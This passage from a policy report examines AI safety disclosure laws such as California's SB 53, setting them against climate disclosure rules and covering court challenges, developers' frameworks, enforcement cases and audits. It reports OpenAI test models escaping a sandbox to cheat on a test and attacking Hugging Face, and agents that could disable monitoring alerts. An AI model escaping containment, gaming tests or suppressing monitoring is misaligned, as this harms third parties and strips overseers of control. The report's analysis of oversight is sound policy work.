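If a court applied strict scrutiny, it would probably find California's interest in preventing mass casualties compelling. The state would have more trouble showing that its law is narrowly tailored. The *Sanchez* court suggested voluntary disclosure as an alternative to SB 261, and several AI developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. The court also suggested direct regulation, which would require a more demanding law than the light-touch one California chose. The state has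 no study comparable to the emissions research to show that published frameworks reduce catastrophic risk.

A successful challenge could leave part of SB 53 in force. The duty to write a framework and follow it regulates conduct as well as speech, so California could try to keep that duty while dropping the requirement to publish. Developers would then plan for their risks in private, as users of toxic chemicals do in Massachusetts. The ban on materially false or misleading statements is also easier to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Among the publication requirements, those covering basic facts in transparency reports look fairly safe, while those covering thresholds and risk conclusions look vulnerable. The requirements to describe governance and security could be upheld or struck down.

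New York and Illinois are in other federal circuits, whose courts may consider *Sanchez* but do not have to follow it. New York's requirement to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each risk could make its law either easier or harder to defend there, because developers would have to disclose more facts about their existing practices but also more opinions about future dangers.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

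The Ninth Circuit already has an AI disclosure case before it. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and forces the company to give up trade secrets. A district court refused an injunction, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The state argues that the law serves an important interest in transparency.

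Under the reasoning in *Sanchez*, the training-data law should be easier to defend than SB 53, because a list of data sources states historical facts about the developer's own operations and describes a product that customers can buy. xAI can reply that the link to a sale is weak, since few customers choose a chatbot by its training data. If xAI wins on free-speech grounds, that would be a strong sign that SB 53 is vulnerable too, because its requirements call for more judgement. A win for California would help it less in defending SB 53, since a court could uphold a requirement to list data sources and still object to one to forecast catastrophe.

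The trade-secret claim matters less for SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. In the Oregon case, the drug makers also argued that disclosure would take their trade secrets without compensation, and the Ninth Circuit rejected that challenge to the law as a whole. xAI could still win on trade secrets alone, but such a ruling would barely affect whether the Constitution allows laws that require published safety frameworks.

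## Early evidence from AI developers' published frameworks

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, developers have published more about how they manage catastrophic risk. OpenAI's new framework covers dangers that its older voluntary policy leaves out. It is much less clear that any developer now manages risk differently, and a watchdog accuses OpenAI of not following the new framework. California sued OpenAI in November, but the title page of its complaint cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. State investigators and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained information that developers had kept private, so they have learned more than readers of published reports could.

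### How developers' frameworks changed

Most leading developers wrote frameworks before any law required one. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. SB 53's effect on these companies must therefore appear as changes to their existing frameworks.

Under its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, OpenAI tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises in this document to assess each new model for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence, and help with chemical, biological, radiological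 and nuclear weapons. For each risk, OpenAI assigns the model to one of three tiers, and the tier determines which safeguards the company must apply.

SB 53 probably explains only part of this change. The four risks are the same as those in the European code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion, a closely related risk, from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the European code is probably why it returned.

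In December 2025, Anthropic also published a separate document for California, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The company said much of it reflected practices it had followed for years. Two months later, the company weakened its voluntary policy. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise and added regular public risk reports. SB 53 lets developers choose their own commitments, so the law did not prevent this change.

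Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, a week before California's governor signed SB 53. The company may have been anticipating the law, as European companies seem to have anticipated the NFRD. The change could also have been a response to the European code, published two months earlier, or part of the voluntary revisions the company had been making since 2024.

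### Why one year cannot isolate the law's effect

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

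The pause could easily have happened without SB 53. The threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is older than the law. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to be careful, because a month before the pause its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. SB 53 may still have added pressure by making published commitments binding.

Researchers studying the British emissions rule could compare the companies it covered with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. No such comparison is possible for SB 53, because it took effect for all the largest American developers on the same day. Developers below its revenue threshold are smaller and usually have less capable models, so their behavior is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would have done without the law.

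Other pressures also changed during the same period. The European duties began in August 2025. In October 2025 California won safety concessions from OpenAI while reviewing its plan to change its corporate structure, according to the state Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Models also became much more capable, which would have changed how developers tested them whatever the law required.

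Catastrophes are the outcome that matters most, but they are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence for or against the law. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent without the law and 1 per cent with it. The law would halve the risk, but the chance of a year without a catastrophe would rise only from 98 to 99 per cent.

Smaller incidents happen more often, but the number recorded depends on how carefully a developer looks for them. A company that improves its monitoring may record more escapes by its models even if fewer occur.

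### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop those models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without these safeguards.

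OpenAI replied that the framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model.

If OpenAI's framework requires the safeguards for high cyber risk alone, OpenAI probably broke it. If the model must also be highly autonomous, whether OpenAI complied depends on whether it measured autonomy well enough. The company admits that it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

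Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the wording ambiguous. Even if it was, OpenAI decided what it meant in the same report that announced the model's release. Developers have more room to interpret their own narrative commitments than companies have to interpret their emissions figures.

Nolan reports that the office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

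### Missing risk tiers in later releases

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. The new complaint is easier to check because it concerns missing information. OpenAI had promised in May to assign risk tiers, but Forlini found none in the documents it published with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

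OpenAI had instead assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, so it did not hide that danger. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, which had just led to an attack on another company.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. The company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices match specific regulatory requirements. On that view, the new framework mostly organizes existing work under legal categories. But OpenAI also commits to specific assessments in the document, and SB 53 requires it to comply with what it publishes.

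The missing tiers alone do not prove a breach. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, which could satisfy a promise to assess its models. But SB 53 also requires published summaries of catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, so OpenAI would still have to show that its summaries covered the catastrophic risks it had assessed. A missing tier for manipulation would be less serious under that requirement, because manipulation alone falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

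A reader who finds no tier cannot tell whether OpenAI skipped the assessment, did it privately or disliked the result. Readers had much the same problem when companies stopped mentioning their 2020 climate targets.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models had escaped an isolated test environment and were reportedly looking for answers to cheat on an internal test. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

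California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. If the allegations are true, this is a clear case of decoupling.

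Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

OpenAI did not necessarily break SB 53 by leaving the other incidents unpublished. The law requires developers to report incidents to the state, not the public, and it defines an incident so narrowly that they may not have to report most escapes during testing at all. Bonta learned of the other incidents by investigating.

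OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. In October, OpenAI had also disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, a danger that SB 53 requires frameworks to address. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

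The case resembles the one against DWS, which also rested on general laws rather than a disclosure rule. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its unfair competition law, so it would take 400 violations to reach $1 million, the maximum SB 53 penalty for a single violation. But the state is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company much more than a fine.

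Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a separate case that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings against them. For example, it quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. If candid warnings help plaintiffs, company lawyers have a reason to make future risk reports vaguer.

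### METR's check on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic let METR examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The speedup matters for catastrophic risk because a company that uses its models to help build their successors may have less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated this acceleration.

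Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can reach through either an observed or an expected speed-up. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic therefore gave less weight than METR did to the effect of its existing models.

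METR challenged the substance of a published report, whereas the practitioners who checked the first CSRD reports rarely qualified their conclusions. METR's criticism does not establish that Anthropic misled anyone. Measuring how much AI contributes to research requires judgement, and SB 53 exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The public cannot fully check METR's work either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up their research. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. SB 53 does not require developers to give anyone the kind of access METR had.

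### Which AI risks large companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) extends beyond the leading developers to the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers, most of them at MIT FutureTech, collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for mentions of 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model classified the relevant passages, and people checked every classification.

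A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response. Even by this low standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus about 8 percentage points.

Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Saeri and colleagues also compared the results with a survey of 272 AI risk experts and found that companies in the roles experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

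The sample includes only listed companies, so it leaves out several developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both discuss loss of control at length, and including them would raise the 15 per cent figure. Few listed companies develop general-purpose models, so a small number of answers may also change the percentages considerably.

The study provides a baseline but does not test the effects of SB 53. The researchers gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026, so many of the annual reports would have predated the law. Whether a company acknowledges a risk is also weak evidence of whether it manages that risk, since it can do either without the other.

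Saeri and colleagues support AI risk reporting partly by citing the 8 per cent emissions cut at British companies under a disclosure rule, but that rule required companies to report a measured figure. Asking companies which AI risks they recognise is closer to the TCFD's narrative disclosures, and researchers have barely tested how those affect companies' conduct.

### AI incidents and securities filings

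*Whose Risks Count?*, by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), compared companies' warnings with what later went wrong. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI caused harm, and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 kinds of risk, and people checked samples of the results.

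The researchers had company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. For each incident, they checked whether the company had warned of that kind of risk beforehand and whether it disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident.

| | Had disclosed the risk before the incident | Had not disclosed it before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
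| Did not disclose it afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half the incidents involved a kind of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. The share depends on how broadly the researchers match disclosures to incidents, and it falls to 26 per cent if they count a warning about any AI harm as covering every incident.

Companies' filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the information people receive. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose that kind of risk before or after the changes.

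A rule designed for investors would probably leave this gap, since harm to a Turkish newspaper may never cost Alphabet anything. SB 53 fills part of the gap because it covers harm to other people, but only for catastrophic risks. The study also covers only companies that file with the SEC, so it provides little evidence about privately held developers.

Even where companies had disclosed a risk, almost half of the valid matches rested on a broad statement about the company's AI as a whole. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of incidents themselves. Earlier cybersecurity research, summarised by Allmendinger and colleagues, suggests that official pressure can make risk warnings less informative. Companies that warned of cyber risk used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, but that link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to publish warnings regardless of how exposed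 they were.

### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

In November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere judged the law mainly by whether it would help governments learn. They called it a critical first step but said California still needed stronger independent evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the state. They also wanted California to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The state must still decide how detailed frameworks should be and which incidents deserve attention first.

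By that standard, the Hugging Face case is a mixed result. California learned about dozens of unpublished incidents, but through an investigation that OpenAI allegedly resisted. The report is also more a guide to carrying out the law than an evaluation of its effects. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including one author at Anthropic, another at California's emergency office and an adviser at OpenAI.

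In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect those models better against cyberattacks throughout development. The state would then set some of the rules instead of leaving them to developers.

A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned Governor Newsom in a letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The company did not support SB 53 until he signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but later backed the stronger laws in New York and Illinois.

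The July attack may have persuaded OpenAI that the existing rules were too weak, but the company also had commercial reasons to want new ones. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research, and a legal requirement would impose similar burdens on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect established developers from smaller competitors, but might still be necessary as models become more capable.

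OpenAI has since supported a California bill to create a system of independent safety assessments and another to set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. If assessors get enough access, those bills could make checks like METR's less dependent on a developer's consent.

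## Which lessons transfer to AI framework laws

Lawmakers should not expect AI framework laws to match the improvements of 7 to 16 per cent that most studies of emissions disclosure rules found. Those rules required many similar companies to publish the same measured figure every year, and no such figure exists for catastrophic AI risk. The climate record is a better guide to how disclosure goes wrong. Companies wrote empty statements, stopped mentioning targets they had missed and apparently moved some emissions to places the rules did not cover. AI developers could do much the same. AI disclosure also has some advantages, notably that there are few companies and many of their readers are experts.

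### Measuring a danger that rarely strikes

Disclosure is weaker for AI than for carbon emissions because AI test results have no common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whichever company emits it, so readers can add up tonnes and compare companies. Two AI developers may each report that a model completed 40 per cent of its hacking tasks, but one may have set easier tasks and the other may have given its model better tools and more attempts. SB 53 does use one common quantity, the computing power that goes into training, but this measures a model's size, and a developer could double its safeguards without changing it.

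Emissions also occur every year, so a company that announces a cut must soon show it in its figures. But a developer with poor protection against catastrophe may go ten years without one, just as a careful developer would. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, where disasters are similarly rare. It cites research that found that nuclear governance in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, and that critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

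Near misses can partly make up for the lack of outcomes to measure each year. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report harms that almost happened, and times when safety procedures failed or staff did not follow them. But if a developer records 40 near misses one year and 20 the next, it may only have monitored its models less closely, so the count means little unless somebody also checks the monitoring. Disclosure is therefore still weaker for AI because harms are rare.

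### A handful of developers and their readers

Peer comparison is weaker when there are few companies. An American factory manager could compare a plant with many others in the same industry, but a large AI developer has only a few real rivals. If these developers all publish equally vague frameworks, none looks worse than the rest.

But enforcement is easier when a law covers only a small number of companies. French officials would have had to pursue nearly a thousand unlisted companies that never filed a carbon report. If one of the largest AI developers failed to publish a framework, watchdogs and journalists would probably notice within days.

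Investors have less power over AI developers than over most companies that climate rules cover. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were private in October 2025 and therefore exempt from the regular reports that listed companies file. This has begun to change at Anthropic, which told investors in November 2026 that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

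Even well-informed shareholders would want less safety than the public does, because they can lose only what they invested. If a company worth $300 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most $300 billion of it.

Listed companies haven't given investors much to act on either. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 56 per cent of the 500 largest American companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, often in boilerplate. They also collected 7,856 filings about AI announcing particular events, and found that almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and licensing.

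They see a better model in the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, under which listed companies must report a material incident within four business days. They judge that the rule, with strong enforcement, made incident reports faster and easier to compare, and that companies now seem to spend more on cybersecurity. More attacks could also explain the extra spending. A similar rule for AI would cover only incidents that matter to investors, so it could miss serious harm to other people.

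On the other hand, the people who read AI developers' safety frameworks are unusually able to judge the content. METR and the Midas Project follow the developers closely, and rival companies employ people who can tell a hard test from an easy one. This makes disclosure more effective for AI frameworks than for climate reports aimed at ordinary investors, although an expert without access to internal data still can't tell whether a developer ran a test properly.

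Employees may be another advantage for AI framework laws. Researchers who understand the tests can notice when a published account is wrong, and developers would find them hard to replace. DWS's head of sustainability exposed the firm's exaggerated claims. California and Illinois protect AI workers who report dangers, but there is little evidence so far on how often such workers would speak up.

### Secrets and fast-changing models

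Public disclosure is weaker for AI than for emissions because some of the most important information could be dangerous to publish. An emissions figure doesn't help anybody pollute, but a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen, or of which actions a monitoring system misses, could help an attacker. Developers therefore have a good reason to withhold such details, and they can give the same reason for withholding results that are merely embarrassing.

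Kolt and colleagues suggest giving different readers different information. Details of how a developer trains its models would go only to governments. Information on risks, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts, and other developers, but to other developers only if they share their own. The public would have to trust these readers to act on what they learn.

The speed of AI development both weakens and strengthens disclosure. A cement kiln runs for decades, so an annual report on it stays accurate for a while, but an annual report on AI may describe a model that the company has already replaced. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a report with each new model. However, developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and Kierans and colleagues warn that regulators can be unaware of this use for long periods. Illinois will follow California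 in requiring large developers to send a state agency summaries of the risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

Fast change also makes the laws harder to evaluate. Researchers needed data up to 2018 to see that the effect of Britain's 2013 emissions rule had faded. By the time anyone completes a similar study of SB 53, its computing threshold may no longer identify the most dangerous models. However, a developer can delay a release or restrict access to a model within a day, while a new kiln takes years to build, so a disclosure rule that did influence developers could change their conduct much sooner.

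### Six lessons for drafting AI laws

The grades below apply to the advice for AI laws, so a solid climate finding can still produce a weakly supported lesson.

**The law should require some figures that all developers calculate by a common method (weakly supported).** British companies and American factories cut emissions relative to others after such figures became public. But those figures measured the harm itself, and most of the figures an AI law could require would be about safety work. The law should also put the figures where people will look. Mine safety seems to have improved when companies had to repeat already public safety records in their financial reports.

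**Laws should require a dated record of changed and missed commitments (well supported as a way to keep failures visible).** Researchers could find no outcome for 31 per cent of companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Similarly, OpenAI promised risk tiers that a reporter could not find in its later publications. SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but not to keep a list of old promises or announce the ones they missed. Such a record may not change conduct by itself, since investors and rating agencies barely reacted when companies missed their climate targets.

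**Laws should draw boundaries that companies cannot easily move activity across (weakly supported).** British companies' foreign suppliers emitted more after the 2013 rule, though studies disagree about how much of the companies' emissions cut was shifted elsewhere. An AI developer could keep a dangerous model for internal use, or train a smaller model on a larger one's answers to stay below the computing threshold. A duty that begins when anyone first gets access to a capable model would be harder to avoid than one that begins at release.

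**Laws should give someone with access to internal information the job of checking the content (well supported as a way to find problems).** The SEC could compare DWS's policy with its internal records, METR found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research, and California learned of dozens of OpenAI incidents that the company had not published. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often checks would find problems or how developers would respond. The check must also cover substance, because assurance practitioners rarely qualified their conclusions on the first CSRD reports.

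**Penalties should exceed the gain from not disclosing (weakly supported).** Nearly half of the unlisted French companies ignored a carbon-reporting law with small fines, although most British companies comply with a similar duty that has no dedicated penalty. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is still very low for the largest developers. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. Heavy fines only for broken promises would encourage vague promises, so a law should also penalise leaving out required facts.

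**A law's factual requirements could be drafted to stand alone (conjecture).** *Sanchez* suggests that measured facts are easier to defend than forecasts, but no court has yet applied its reasoning to an AI framework law. Lawmakers could put dates, test results and counts in a separate section with its own purpose, deadline and penalty, and state that this section should remain in force if a court strikes down the sections on thresholds and forecasts.

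### A vague promise rewritten as a checkable disclosure

Consider an invented sentence of a kind that could appear in almost any framework: "We rigorously evaluate our frontier models before significant deployments and promptly address any issues we identify." The developer decides what counts as rigorous, significant and prompt, so nobody could show that it had broken the promise. A quarterly disclosure on the same subject might read:

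> From July to September 2027, we gave employees or automated agents access to four new models. For three of them, we completed every test in our framework before anyone used the model. The fourth, Model D, ran for 11 days before we finished testing its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Our staff spent 2,900 hours evaluating the four models, and outside testers spent 620. We found 18 serious weaknesses, meaning flaws that let a tester get past a safeguard. We fixed 14 of them, in a median of 9 days. The other four remain open, the oldest for 61 days.

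An auditor could compare the access logs with the dates on the test results, and the hours with timesheets and invoices. Readers without those records could check less, but they would expect the next report to list each of the four open weaknesses as fixed or still open. If the developer released Model D in August, readers could also ask whether it had finished the tests first.

The disclosure contains no forecast and no opinion about how dangerous AI is. Under the reasoning in *Sanchez*, this should make it easier to defend than a description of catastrophic risk, although the developer could object that the definition of a "serious weakness" involves judgement.

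Every figure in the example can be gamed. The table adds a fourth candidate, based on Kolt and colleagues' proposal that developers report when they did not follow their own procedures.

| Quantity | How a developer could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation hours | Run long but easy tests, or count computer time as staff time | Separate totals for staff, outside testers and automated tests, for each kind of risk |
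| Share of internal deployments tested before use | Call early use an "experiment", or add minor models to raise the share | Counting from the first access in the logs, with a separate entry for the most capable model |
| Days from finding to fix | Record problems late, close them after a partial fix, or leave difficult ones open so that they never enter the median | Publishing the number and age of open problems, with an auditor retesting a sample of closed ones |
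| Safety steps skipped | Rewrite the procedure to make the step optional | Listing changes to procedures next to the count |

A percentage like the one in the second row can easily mislead. The developer in the example tested three of its four models before use, or 75 per cent. If it also deployed 16 minor variants and tested all of them first, it could report 19 out of 20, or 95 per cent, even though Model D still ran untested for 11 days.

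The share tested before use is probably the most useful of these quantities, because it records a decision that matters and auditors can check it against logs. Evaluation hours are the least useful, because they measure effort rather than quality and will fall as developers automate more of their testing. A large number of weaknesses is also hard to interpret, since a developer that searches thoroughly will find more.

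None of these quantities measures the chance of a catastrophe, and there is little evidence that improving them would reduce that chance. A state could collect them privately for two years before requiring publication, then check whether developers that often use untested models also have more incidents. With only a handful of companies, the answer would be rough.

### The auditors due by December 2026 and California's audit laws

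In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which outside auditors would check their safety controls. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company, SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
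- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

In December the companies agreed on deadlines. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

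The accord could give auditors the access that outside readers lack. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Their reports go to the company's own board, so the public may never learn what they found. Trump called the accord morally binding, but AI companies could leave it as easily as banks left their net-zero alliance once membership became politically awkward.

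California took a more formal route when Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). His office called them the first in the nation, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia.

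SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. According to the text of the law on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page, these organisations may accept payment from the developers they assess, but only at market rates and never on terms that depend on the result. They must also remain free of the developer's control. An earlier version would have gone further by creating a state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

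AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). Auditors may not take on work if a financial or other relationship would impair their independence, and the agency can remove those that break the rules. CalMatters' *AB 1405* page shows that an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking a job with the client only while they are working on the audit.

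Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. This is explicit in SB 813, which the office of its author, Senator McNerney, calls a "voluntary flexible framework". SB 813 does offer one incentive, which is that in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The danger is that courts come to treat the existence of an audit as proof of care, much as judges accepted equal-opportunity offices as evidence of fair treatment.

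The public may also learn little from California's audits. The verification organisations must report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require them to include what they found about particular models. Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the client.

Illinois, by contrast, requires large developers to undergo yearly audits and publish the main findings. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. These audits begin a year before California's register is due to open, so the first auditors will probably start work without it.

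### Objections on cost, secrets and box-ticking

Business groups object that audits will be expensive and that nobody has agreed how to do them. The Business Software Alliance opposed both California bills because it expected them to create separate state rules while national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reports. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce, at a committee hearing, called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" and said that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust".

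Cost is less of a concern for the state framework laws, since their main duties fall on the largest developers. SB 813 also directs the agency to accept, where practicable, an audit a developer has already obtained under similar rules, so one audit might satisfy both California and Illinois. Delay may be a bigger burden than expense, because a developer that must finish its tests before using a model will sometimes have to wait. But such delay is also one of the changes in conduct the laws are meant to produce.

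The objection about standards is stronger. Auditors can check whether a test took place before a model went into use, even without agreement on how much safety is enough. But they need such an agreement to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and none exists yet. It would therefore make sense to start with factual audits and add judgements about adequacy later.

Developers can reasonably object that publication may reveal trade secrets or help attackers, but a company can often publish a result without the method. An attacker learns far less from "Four serious weaknesses remain open" than from a description of the weaknesses. An auditor can read the full version, as the Illinois law provides, and say whether each redaction is justified. Some risk remains, because every additional reader could leak the information. SB 813 requires the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses, among other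 issues, when deciding whether to suspend a verification organisation.

The objection about box-ticking is the hardest to answer, because climate reporting offers many examples of it. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation as a field where paperwork supports real checks. Standards for aircraft software require documentation that an inspector can trace through a program's whole life. But regulators can also ground unsafe aircraft, so paperwork alone does not explain aviation's safety.

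Lawmakers can make box-ticking harder by having auditors test developers' claims as well as read them. In the example above, the auditor could pick five of the 14 weaknesses that the developer reported as fixed and try to exploit them again. If two could still be exploited, the developer would have to correct its published figures and explain what had gone wrong.
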